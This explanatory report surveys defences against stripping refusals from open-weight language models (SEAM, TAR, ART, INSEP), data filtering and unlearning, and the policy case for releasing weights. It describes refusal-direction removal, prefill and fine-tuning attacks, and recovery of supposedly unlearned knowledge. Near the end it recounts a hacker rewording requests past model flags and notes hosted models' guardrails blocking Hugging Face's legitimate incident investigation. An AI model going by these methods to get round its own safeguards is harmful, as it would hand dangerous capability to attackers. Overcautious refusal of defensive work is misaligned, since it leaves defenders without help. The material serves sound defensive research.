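SEAM offered almost no protection against weight edits, because its trap depends on the attacker following a gradient. The attacker also doesn't need to teach the model anything, since refusal training leaves the model's harmful knowledge in place. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety will require removing that knowledge, which developers attempt through data filtering and unlearning.

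TAR looks better in the table, but it also lowered the model's MMLU accuracy by 20 points, so part of the improvement may come from damage to the model's capabilities. The paper also reports TAR's HarmBench result inconsistently, as 33% in one table and 77% in another that describes the same search.

The measure favors the attacker because it counts a request as a success if any of 96 versions of the edit produced a harmful answer. When the team chose a single version in advance, that version still succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails requests against SEAM, but on only 6% against TAR. TAR may therefore hinder someone who tries only one edit.

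Combining attacks can also defeat a defence that resists each one separately. On a 3B Llama model with SEAM, the weight edit succeeded 41% of the time and supplying the opening words of the model's reply succeeded 20%, but the two together succeeded 80%.

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) to fill this gap. At each training step, ART finds the edit that most increases harmful answers, applies it to a copy of the model, and then changes the original so that the edited copy becomes worse at giving such answers. ART can be added to a defence against fine-tuning. The next table shows attack success rates on BeaverTails from a separate experiment with Llama 3.1 8B.

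| Defence | After fine-tuning | After a weight edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART helped against the weight edit but not against fine-tuning. TAR with ART was the best combination overall, but an attacker still succeeded on at least 43% of requests. The weight edit's success rate against TAR was 83% here, compared with 26% in the first experiment. The rate for the undefended model also rose, from 85% to 99%, so the second test was probably harsher, but that alone doesn't explain the change. This makes the 26% figure risky for developers to rely on.

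On Gemma 3 1B, ART reduced the success rate of the weight edit from 93% to 49%, but it also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 0% to 11%.

### Spreading refusal over more words and directions

A single weight edit is effective at removing refusal because refusal is concentrated in a few directions, and training might be able to spread it out. One method proposed in 2025, extended refusals, distributes the refusal over many positions in the reply so that it depends less on the first few words. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method's inventors tested it on three models against one kind of weight edit and did not compare it with any other defence. Developers therefore have too little evidence to rely on it.

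*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) offers an explanation of why refusal becomes so concentrated. Safety training often uses refusals that begin with the same word. Each example pushes the model's activations towards making that word more likely, so the pushes point in roughly the same direction.

Labunets measures concentration with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variation in a set of activations. For the first words of the training refusals, it has a simple formula:

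stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common first word)

If all 80 refusals in a training set begin with "I", the stable rank is 1. If four first words are used 20 times each, the largest share is 0.25 and the stable rank is 4. But if one of the four begins 50 of the 80 refusals, the largest share is 0.625 and the stable rank is 1.6. Adding a few unusual openings to a large set of identical ones therefore raises the stable rank very little.

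Labunets fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals that began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different words, to test whether variety makes refusals harder to remove. Labunets compared the first saved version of each model that refused at least 60% of the questions. Models trained on more varied openings had activations with a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction reduced their refusals less.

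Varying the refusals in the training data takes little effort, and a developer could combine it with other defences. But the experiment covered one small model and did not test attacks that remove several directions, which are the obvious response to a defence that spreads refusal over several. Labunets considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence. Developers should also check how the trained model begins its refusals, because in a related test OLMo's own refusals had much less varied openings than those in the dataset.

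### Making requests harder to separate

An attacker finds the refusal direction by comparing the average activation for harmful requests with the average for harmless ones. ReFAT and ART train the model to refuse without this direction, which the attacker can still find. INSEP, which Brugere and colleagues at JPMorgan published in November 2026, tries to keep the attacker from finding a useful direction by training the model so that activations for harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction.

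INSEP measures how far apart the two groups are with this formula, applied to their positions along the refusal direction:

**separability = (harmful mean − harmless mean)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)**

The variance measures how widely the positions in a group are spread around their mean.

| Case | Harmful mean | Harmless mean | Variances | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 16 / 2 = 8 |
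| Means moved closer | 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 / 2 = 0.5 |
| All activations halved | 2 | 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 4 / 0.5 = 8 |

The two groups barely overlap at a separability of 8 but overlap heavily at 0.5, where the difference between their means reveals much less about refusal. The formula divides by the variances because, as the last row shows, the model could otherwise satisfy INSEP by shrinking every activation. This would bring the means closer together, but the attacker would find the same direction as before.

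At each training step, INSEP draws a batch of harmful and harmless requests, picks the ones easiest to separate, and adjusts the model to bring them closer together. It recalculates the direction every time, as an attacker would. Three further terms train the model to keep its original refusals to harmful requests, keep its original answers to harmless ones, and refuse even when someone has written an agreeable opening for its reply.

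INSEP makes harmful and harmless requests overlap only along the refusal direction, so the model can still tell them apart and refuse only the harmful ones. Brugere and colleagues checked this on Llama 3.2 1B by measuring how often a random harmful request lay further along that direction than a random harmless one. The rate fell from 99.7% before training to 48.8% afterwards, which is about chance. Another direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly. Removing that other direction brought out few harmful answers, which suggests that it reflects what a request is about and does not control whether the model refuses.

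### INSEP's trial of seven defences

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with ReFAT, ART and four other defences on eight models from six families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters:

- AMRA disguises the signals that an attacker uses to locate refusal.
- Representation rerouting disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful content.
- Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains the model against disturbances to its activations.
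- Booster is a defence against harmful fine-tuning.

The team attacked each model in five ways. Four were weight edits, including one that searches automatically for the most effective edit and one that removes several directions. The fifth attack supplied the opening of the model's reply. The team trained each defence three times on each model and repeated three of the four weight edits three times on each trained copy.

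The trial ranked the defences by a composite score from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − harm) × (lowest of coherence, directness and harmless requests not refused) × (share of MMLU accuracy kept)

Harm is a classifier's rating of how fully the model complied with harmful requests. Coherence is the share of replies that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that address the question. On Qwen2.5 7B, INSEP had an average harm of 0.075. Its lowest quality figure was 0.936, the share of harmless requests it did not refuse. It lost no MMLU accuracy, so its score was (1 − 0.075) × 0.936 × 1, or about 0.87. The undefended model scored 0.47.

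The score includes quality because a model that no longer gives useful answers also has low harm. LAT reduced harm to 0.003 on Llama 3.2 1B, but the model refused about 87% of harmless requests. AMRA reduced harm to 0.007 on Gemma 2 2B, but only 17% of replies addressed the question. Ranking by harm alone would have put both methods above INSEP on those models.

The table gives each defence's mean score across the models, first averaging harm over the five attacks and then counting only the most harmful attack.

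| Defence | Mean score, average attack | Mean score, worst attack | Models where it scored below no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0 of 8 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.563 | 0.323 | 3 of 8 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 | 2 of 8 |
| LAT | 0.517 | 0.215 | 2 of 8 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 | 3 of 8 |
| No defence | 0.469 | 0.170 | – |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 | 5 of 8 |
| AMRA | 0.378 | 0.326 | 4 of 7 |

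Every rival did worse than no defence on at least two models, so a developer can't assume that adding a published defence is harmless. The worst-attack column matters more, for the same reason as with steering vectors. LAT's score fell by more than half between the two columns, while INSEP's fell by 7%.

ReFAT ranked surprisingly low in the trial, given its 2024 results. The trial used mostly different models and let the attacker pick the most effective of several edits. These differences may explain the gap, but the trial doesn't show which one mattered.

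INSEP's lead is partly due to tuning, because each method ran with its default settings. When the team searched 100 settings per method on Qwen2.5 7B, representation rerouting's best score rose from 0.459 to 0.763 and AMRA's from 0.416 to 0.743. Both were still below INSEP's default score of 0.864, which rose to 0.949 in the same search. However, INSEP made Phi-4 refuse about 22% of harmless requests, and on Mistral 7B it scored slightly worse than representation rerouting under the worst attack.

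The prompts that the attacks used to locate refusal largely overlapped with INSEP's training data, which could have favoured INSEP. To check this on Llama 3.2 1B, the team gave the attacker prompts from a different collection. Harm was 0.033 with INSEP and 0.489 without it, so the overlap does not seem to explain the result on that model. The team did not test an attacker who searches for a new direction by optimising directly against the defended model.

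### A gain that reversed under a different test

*Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* (Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein, New York University, 2026), a study of a related defence, shows how much the missing attacker could matter. The defence, representation matching, trains a model to bring its average activations for harmful and harmless requests closer together. The study combines it with distillation, which trains the model to imitate the original model's predictions so that its behaviour changes as little as possible.

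The test removed one direction from the model, looked for the next one in the altered model, and repeated this for up to 20 directions. The original Llama 3.2 1B clearly refused fewer than 30% of harmful requests after 4 directions were removed, while the trained version took 11. The trained model also made fewer false refusals (3.6% compared with 7.8%), and its MMLU score hardly changed.

The test had followed an earlier convention and searched for directions only in the first 80% of the model's layers. When Merchan and colleagues searched all the layers, the trained model needed only 3 directions, while the untouched one stayed above the limit through all 20. Training had apparently moved some of the refusal signal into the layers that the first test left out.

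Oddly, a wider search worked much worse on the untouched model. The search picks the direction that looks best at each step, so an early choice can lead to a poor set overall. A real attacker could run both searches and keep the better result. That would take 4 directions for the untouched model and 3 for the trained one, so by that measure the training gave no protection.

Two more tests gave the same result. After an attack that optimised four directions together against each model, the trained version refused 22.2% of harmful requests and the untouched one 31.2%. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, even in the original test, removing refusals took 1 direction for the trained model and 2 for the untouched one. Testing on different requests had not exposed the problem. With directions found on the original data, removing refusals on the new requests took 8 directions for the trained Llama and 1 for the untouched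 one, so testing on new requests is a poor substitute for trying new attacks.

Merchan and colleagues also tested ReFAT, which resisted the optimised attack better than representation matching did. But it made the model refuse 21% to 24% of harmless requests, depending on the length of training. In a separate experiment, they added distillation to ReFAT's form of training, which cut false refusals from 27.2% to 1.6%. The combined version scored 3.7 points lower on MMLU than the original model.

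These results show that a large gain under one search can disappear under another, so outside testers need to test INSEP with different searches too. INSEP would not necessarily fail in the same way, because it is a different method and its tests included several attacks that searched across layers.

### Fine-tuning remains the harder problem

INSEP does not protect against fine-tuning. On Llama 3.2 1B, 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning produced a harm score of 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 with no defence. All seven defences scored within 0.07 of the undefended model, and four were slightly worse than it. Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their ranking because it is a separate threat and did not distinguish between the defences. The result is still a serious concern for developers, because an attacker who fine-tuned this model would have got about the same result whichever defence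 it had.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *TamperBench*, the Waterloo team's test of 21 open-weight models. They used nine kinds of tampering, mostly forms of fine-tuning, and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without that limit, some altered models appeared harmful but may have been too damaged to be useful.

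Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B that already had a defence such as TAR or ReFAT. Every model scored above 0.74 on a harm scale from 0 to 1 under its most harmful attack.

According to Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, papers often claim that a defence resists thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers find that the best defences survive several hundred. An attacker can run that many steps at little cost.

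INSEP currently has the most evidence for stopping weight edits, which many people who want an unrestricted model will try first because they are quick. TAR with ART did best against fine-tuning in the tests by Kuo and colleagues, but TAR caused a loss of ability that few developers would accept.

### A checklist for claims of tamper resistance

A credible claim should meet four conditions.

1. The attackers adapted to the defence. They recalculated the refusal direction on the defended model and searched more widely than the defence did in training. When Brugere and colleagues widened the search against INSEP on Llama 3.2 1B, the worst harm score was 0.328. A version of INSEP trained for the wider search brought it down to 0.133. Outsiders should also be able to attack the defended weights. Hossain and colleagues could test five defences because their inventors had published the weights,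 but Brugere and colleagues released none.

2. The testers fine-tuned the defended model. They tried many settings and continued for more steps than the defence simulated in training. The claim should say how many steps it took to remove the refusals, since "resists fine-tuning" could mean ten steps or ten thousand.

3. The defence worked on several model families and in repeated training runs. Hossain and colleagues found signs that safety and instruction training affects tamper resistance in opposite ways in Llama 3 and Qwen3, so a result from one family may not carry over. Repeated runs matter because some defences are erratic. AMRA's average score of 0.416 on Qwen2.5 7B had a standard error of 0.197 over three runs.

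4. The model is still useful. The claim should report coherence, false refusals and general ability, and explain how the testers scored them. Merchan and colleagues marked the same GSM8K answers in two ways, once requiring a set format and once accepting the last number in the reply. The longer ReFAT training appeared to cost 12 points by the first method and less than 3 by the second.

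## Removing dangerous knowledge from the model

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, so anyone who removes the refusals can reach all of it. The alternative is a model with less of this knowledge, which lowers the accuracy term in the safety-gap study's formula, accuracy × compliance rate. Even a copy that complies with every request can then provide little dangerous information.

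Developers can filter text on a dangerous subject out of the training data so the model never learns it, or they can try to erase the knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. Unlearning takes much less compute because it doesn't require training a new model, but filtering has so far withstood tampering far better.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) lists filtering among five current safeguard practices. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) looked at what AI companies had published and found several mentions of filtering and no precise account of what a company had removed or how well the filtering had worked.

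### The Deep Ignorance experiments

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the full data and the others on data without most of the text related to biological threats.

To find that text, the team used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strong filter discarded all the flagged documents, 8.42% of those in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the final stage and restore those it labeled harmless. It restored nearly half, so the strong filter probably discards a lot of ordinary science. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

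A model can get a middling score on the WMDP biology questions with very little knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two stricter versions of the test. One keeps only questions that other models could not answer from the choices alone. The other never shows the choices and measures the probability the model assigns to the wording of each answer.

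On the second version, the filtered models scored at about chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models protected by circuit breaking (called representation rerouting in the INSEP trial). The team saw no loss of ability in subjects other than biology.

The team fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, over roughly 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with defences added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, even though it taught the model nothing about biological threats. It had no effect on the filtered models, presumably because they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

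The attack ended after 10,000 steps, which took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. An attacker could run it for longer or collect better text. But this would mean teaching the model a subject, which is harder than getting it to output knowledge it already has.

O'Brien and colleagues also added false information about biological threats to the training data, expecting it to reduce the models' knowledge further, but it often raised their scores. They suspect the false documents taught the models enough about the style of the subject to guess better.

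### Dangerous information in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. An attacker who already has the right document, or who connects the model to a search tool, can therefore get around the filter without changing any weights.

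Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstract even when it contained the answer. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection across the attacks. But no model withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together.

How much this matters is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can search for a document can also read it, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for an agent that reads hundreds of papers and works out how they fit together, which a novice could not do alone.

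For a hosted model, the same weakness can be an advantage. The operator could run a filtered model for everyone and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for vetted users.

### Knowledge that a developer can switch off

Filtering produces a model with a fixed set of knowledge, so a developer who wants to sell a virology model to vetted laboratories and release a safer one to the public has to train two models. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an attempt by Anthropic and the company AE Studio to get both from a single training run.

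The method, GRAM, adds extra neurons to every layer and divides them into modules, one for each sensitive subject. On ordinary text, the model trains as usual. On virology text, training freezes the general weights and updates only the virology module, so the virology knowledge collects there. Deleting the module removes that knowledge. With four modules, each of which can be kept or deleted, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

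Deleting a GRAM module worked about as well as filtering at all seven model sizes tested, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The resulting model also resisted retraining on a small amount of malicious data about as well as a filtered model did. A developer would have to delete the module before publishing the model's weights, since a copy that still contains the module is an unfiltered model.

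*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design, with a pool of "sink" neurons that store what the model memorises from each source. Switching off a source's neurons produced a model close to one retrained without that source. When different sources shared more of the neurons, some knowledge leaked into the rest of the network. Like filtering, both designs depend on sorting the text correctly before training, and neither helps a developer whose model is already finished.

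### Evidence that unlearning hides knowledge

Unlearning is meant for that developer. The usual standard for success is a model equivalent to one retrained without the unwanted material. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that no existing method reliably meets this standard, and that better benchmark scores mostly reflect better suppression of answers.

The most direct evidence comes from Shone and Dunlap's November 2026 study, which also used neurons for steering. They examined public models that other researchers had put through unlearning to remove the knowledge tested by WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the main figures in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

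In the usual test, a model chooses between the letters A to D, and some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of each answer. A model might give all four letters about the same probability, but give the text of the correct answer 2% and the text of each wrong one less than 0.5%. It would fail the first test even though it still held the information. In this second test, 14 of 23 unlearned models ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

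Some of those first places may come from clues in the wording, like the longest-answer trick in the biology questions. A second experiment is harder to explain this way. In several of the unlearned models, returning a few dozen of each model's about 460,000 neurons to their earlier behaviour put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. With two of the methods, undoing a single shift in the activations raised the share of questions with the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

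So few neurons could hardly have stored all those answers. In the companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually means changing many neurons, between 44 and 273 for 15 of the 18 facts they tested. The knowledge must have stayed elsewhere in the network while a small change kept it from reaching the output.

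One of the two forms of blocking trained the model to scramble its own calculations whenever it read text about cybersecurity. The methods that did this looked most successful in the usual test, so the nine models that did not rank the correct answers first may just have hidden them better. An earlier research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, found the same kind of blocking in a well-known method from 2024, which floods the residual stream with "junk" on hazardous topics. This is in effect conditional steering trained into the weights, and removing the junk mostly restored coherent answers.

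Other methods, including TAR, let the model compute the answer and then suppressed it in the last layers. They did this by amplifying some neurons that are active on all kinds of text. TAR made these neurons hundreds of times as active as before, and the rest made them 3 to 50 times as active. Such a large change on ordinary text may be one reason TAR reduces a model's general ability so much.

Filtered models passed a test similar to the one these models failed. When O'Brien and colleagues scored the wording of each answer, the filtered models performed near chance on biology questions. The two tests used different subjects and models, but the results fit the idea that filtering prevents a model from learning the knowledge, while the other method blocks access to it.

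### Recovering facts without being told them

Deeb and Roger proposed a test that does not require looking inside the model. Suppose a developer tries to remove 100 unrelated facts from a model, and an attacker then fine-tunes it on 50 of them. If the model can then answer questions about the other 50, it can't have learned them from the attacker, because the facts are unrelated, so they must still have been in the weights. According to 凤凰网, accuracy on the untaught facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

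Hidden knowledge is a problem for hosted models too, because prompts alone can bring some of it out. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that Microsoft researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests by rewording questions and using strategic prompts. The models had passed standard tests of forgetting.

Recovery figures can also be too high. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports that fine-tuning unlearned models on school mathematics raised their WMDP scores for five of six methods. When the researchers read the replies, only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers looked genuine. The rest were self-contradictory or barely readable. A reviewer should therefore ask to see written answers, whether a developer reports that knowledge is gone or a critic reports that it has returned.

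One variation, UNDO, does seem to remove more. It appears in the research listings of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. UNDO starts with ordinary unlearning, then damages a copy of the model with random noise and trains the copy to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. Knowledge that never appears in those outputs is unlikely to reach the copy. On artificial language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% of the computing power. UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP. It still takes a lot of computing power to apply to a finished model, but it could suit a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one.

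### Biology compared with hacking

People often say that removal works better for narrow factual knowledge, such as parts of biology, than for hacking skill, because hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. A model can write good software without information about which mutations help a virus spread, but a model that can find and fix a flaw in a program already has much of what it needs to exploit one.

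*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) uses a toy model to show why deleting one feature can damage another that overlaps with it. In a simplified version, a network stores the strengths of two features, a and b, in one hidden number, z = a − b. It reports A when z is positive and B when z is negative. To remove B, a developer can lower the output for B or delete z.

| Input | Hidden number z | Original output | Output for B suppressed | z deleted |
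|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at strength 2 | 2 | A = 2, B = 0 | A = 2, B = 0 | A = 0, B = 0 |
| B at strength 2 | −2 | A = 0, B = 2 | A = 0, B = 0 | A = 0, B = 0 |

Suppression gives exactly the outputs the developer wanted, but z is still −2 when B is present, so a small change can bring B back. Deleting z permanently removes both B and A, so training that rewards a model for keeping A will favour suppression.

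Real models use some of the same parts for unrelated subjects. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that helps the model produce the word "John" in answers about both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and who wrote one of the Gospels. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) tried to block the knowledge behind WMDP's cybersecurity questions while a model ran, but the control also caught ordinary computing questions, such as which key verifies a digital signature. One feature the control relied on may have tracked a confident style of answering more than knowledge of security.

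In GRAM, by contrast, one module held cybersecurity knowledge and another a little-used programming language, and deleting a module did not reduce general performance. But the team measured how well the model predicted text, not how well it performed tasks. A model could become worse at predicting articles about hacking and still find flaws in code, because it learned to read code from the rest of its training data. None of these experiments had a filtered model try to write working exploits, as GLM-5.3 did on ExploitBench. Developers would need that test before relying on filtering to prevent hacking.

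The claim also overstates the case for biology. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) says that chemical and biological knowledge, like cybersecurity knowledge, has both good and harmful uses, and warns that models can combine harmless pieces or reconstruct what a developer removed. Limiting unlearning to biology doesn't solve the problem either, because harmless fine-tuning undid circuit breaking there too.

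The claim is therefore plausible for filtering. There is good evidence that filtering works for a set of biological facts, but almost none about whether it would limit hacking. Even the biology evidence comes from small models. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* answered only about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and a much larger model might infer the missing facts from the biology that a filter leaves in. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* raised this concern in 2024 and added that a developer has to get the filter right the first time, because experiments on smaller models will not fully predict the result.

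## Deciding whether to release the weights

A developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so the decision to publish them has to rest on what the model could do for someone who has removed its refusals.

It helps to make this decision in a fixed order. The developer first measures what the model can do with refusals removed and compares that with what people can already get from other models. It then estimates what users and defenders would gain from having the weights. Finally, it chooses among full release, a delay, access for vetted users, and hosting the model without publishing the weights. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, is a useful example because so much of this process happened in public.

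### Abilities that others can add

Further training can make a model much more capable than a test with refusals removed would show. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to additional training of the same base model. The score on ExploitBench, counting partial credit, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%.

GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. A group with enough computing power and training tasks as good as Z.ai's could in principle have made similar gains from the public copy. Few groups have both, but a developer should still treat the measured ability as a minimum and ask what a well-funded user could add.

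Z.ai seems to have been surprised by how much its model improved at exploiting security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai deliberately trained the model on tasks that rewarded finding flaws but did not mean to more than double its score at exploiting them. Developers therefore need to repeat their tests after each round of training, even when the base model stays the same.

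### Marginal risk

The harm that a release adds to what is already possible is its marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose attackers would carry out 100 serious attacks next year without a model and 108 with it. The marginal risk is 8 attacks. Attackers might use the model in 40 of the 108, but they would have carried out 32 of those with other tools.

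Deciding what belongs in the second term is the hard part. The table gives Z.ai's published cyber scores. The ExploitGym score is the number of attack-building tasks, out of 869, that a model completes.

| Model | Public weights | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym tasks in six hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | 77.2% | 24.4% | 39 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Yes | 80.0% | 32.2% | 70 |
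| GLM-5.3 | Yes, from 28 August | 84.5% | 54.4% | 130 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | No | 83.8% | 78.0% | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 83.6% | 76.5% | 293 |

GLM-5.3 scored only 4.5 points higher than Kimi K3 on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws. On the tests of building attacks, it scored 22.2 points higher (ExploitBench) and completed nearly twice as many tasks (ExploitGym). Most of the marginal risk therefore came from building attacks, and a developer that looked only at CyberGym would have missed that risk.

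Mythos 5 doesn't belong in a comparison between GLM-5.3 and the models attackers can already use, even though it scores far higher at building attacks. It is the version of Claude Fable 5 without cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. An attacker who can't get access to it gains nothing from it.

Hosted models that anyone can pay for are harder to classify, because the answer depends on how well their safeguards work. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He had little skill, gave vague instructions and told the models that the work was authorised. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request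 and got what he wanted.

For routine hacking of this kind, an open-weight model of similar ability would have added little. Uren argues that the same man could now use Qwen 3.6 on his own computer. The comparison differs for advanced attacks, because the techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against the Claude models that Fasano and colleagues tested. A developer should make the comparison separately for each kind of harm, and for novices and experts.

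Benchmarks of single tasks can also understate how much a release would help attackers. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task limits most of the criminal economy, but that a private AI agent could help with many tasks at once. An attacker could manage a team of agents as they break into a network, stay there and spread. If the model runs on the attacker's own machines, no operator can notice this and close the account.

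### When small additions accumulate

The usual objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases can add up to a large one. Each developer compares its model with the latest one available, finds a modest difference in risk and releases the weights, so the next developer starts from a higher baseline.

If each release in the invented example raises the number of attacks by 8%, ten releases raise it from 100 to about 216 (100 × 1.08¹⁰). The number more than doubles, although each developer added only 8% to the existing number.

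Something like this happened with the open-weight models in the table. Kimi K3 scored 7.8 points above GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a step that Moonshot AI could truthfully have called small. GLM-5.3 then scored 22.2 points above Kimi K3, bringing the total rise to 30 points between mid-June and the end of August.

A second comparison, against a fixed date, would show how the increases add up. In the example, a developer could set a limit of 130 attacks, compared with the original 100. Three releases bring the total to 126 and the fourth brings it to 136, so the fourth developer would withhold its weights even though its own step was no larger than the others. This seems unfair to the fourth developer, and no single company can enforce such a limit on its rivals. A regulator or an industry agreement would be better suited to that. But a developer can at least publish both comparisons so outsiders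 can see how far the baseline has moved.

Marginal risk is still useful despite this objection. If a model is no better than one that attackers already have, withholding it prevents little harm. The benefits of releasing it are also smaller, because users who already have an equivalent open model gain little from another. Developers tend to overlook this when they cite existing models to argue that a release is harmless and then count all the good their own model could do.

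### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models match the hacking ability of closed models 4 to 7 months later. For models released between January and September 2025, the estimated lag was longer, at 6 to 10 months.

The lower end of the range comes from AISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks. The upper end comes from a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. AISI also did little to tune the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

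Hacking ability seems to spread faster than general ability. In tests by CAISI, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 overall, which put it six months behind closed models, but it trailed them by four months on hacking.

AISI warned that the estimate might not hold for the jump in ability that Mythos Preview brought in April 2026. It did hold for building browser attacks, at least. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's success rate in Anthropic's tests, and Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, British and American government testers had found earlier, in July, that Kimi K3 could not take full control of the program in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20. The article suggested from this that the alarm might exceed the threat, but within weeks an open-weight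 model that could take full control was available for download.

Defenders can use the lag to estimate how long they have before an ability now limited to hosted models becomes available without safeguards. The lag also gives developers an argument for publishing, because if someone else will soon release an equivalent model, withholding theirs only postpones the harm. In the example of 8 extra attacks a year, a rival's release four months later would reduce the marginal risk to 8 × 4/12, or about 3 attacks.

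The calculation is sound if the rival will publish whatever happens. But the rival can reason in the same way. If two developers each expect the other to publish, both can call their own marginal risk small and publish, although neither would have done so alone. A developer that relies on this argument should have good evidence that a competitor will publish, such as a planned release date, and not just a general belief that such models are inevitable.

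### What users and defenders gain

The case for open weights is strong, and the institutes that warn about misuse accept much of it. AISI lists several benefits of open-weight models. People can run the models privately, without sending data back to the developer. They can also adapt the models to their own work and pay only for computing power.

A hospital may be unable to send patient records to an outside company, and a security team may be unable to send its source code or a list of unfixed flaws. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* makes this point about logs and vulnerability reports. Without open-weight models, such users may have no capable model at all. When they run one themselves, they take on the work of a provider, including access controls, logging and monitoring.

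Open weights also free users from decisions by providers and governments. A provider can change or retire a hosted model, while a downloaded copy stays the same for as long as its owner wants. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers, including those who had built products on them, did not get them back until 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026).

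Safety research, including nearly all the experiments described above, depends on the same access, as does AISI's own Model Transparency team. Without open-weight models, only a few companies would know most of what outsiders now know about these safeguards, including how they fail.

The best example of defensive use comes from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. When OpenAI's models broke into its systems in the summer of 2026, the company tried to investigate with leading American models, but their guardrails blocked its requests. It used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Investigators have to examine attack code, and a model can fail to distinguish a request to analyze such code from a request to write it.

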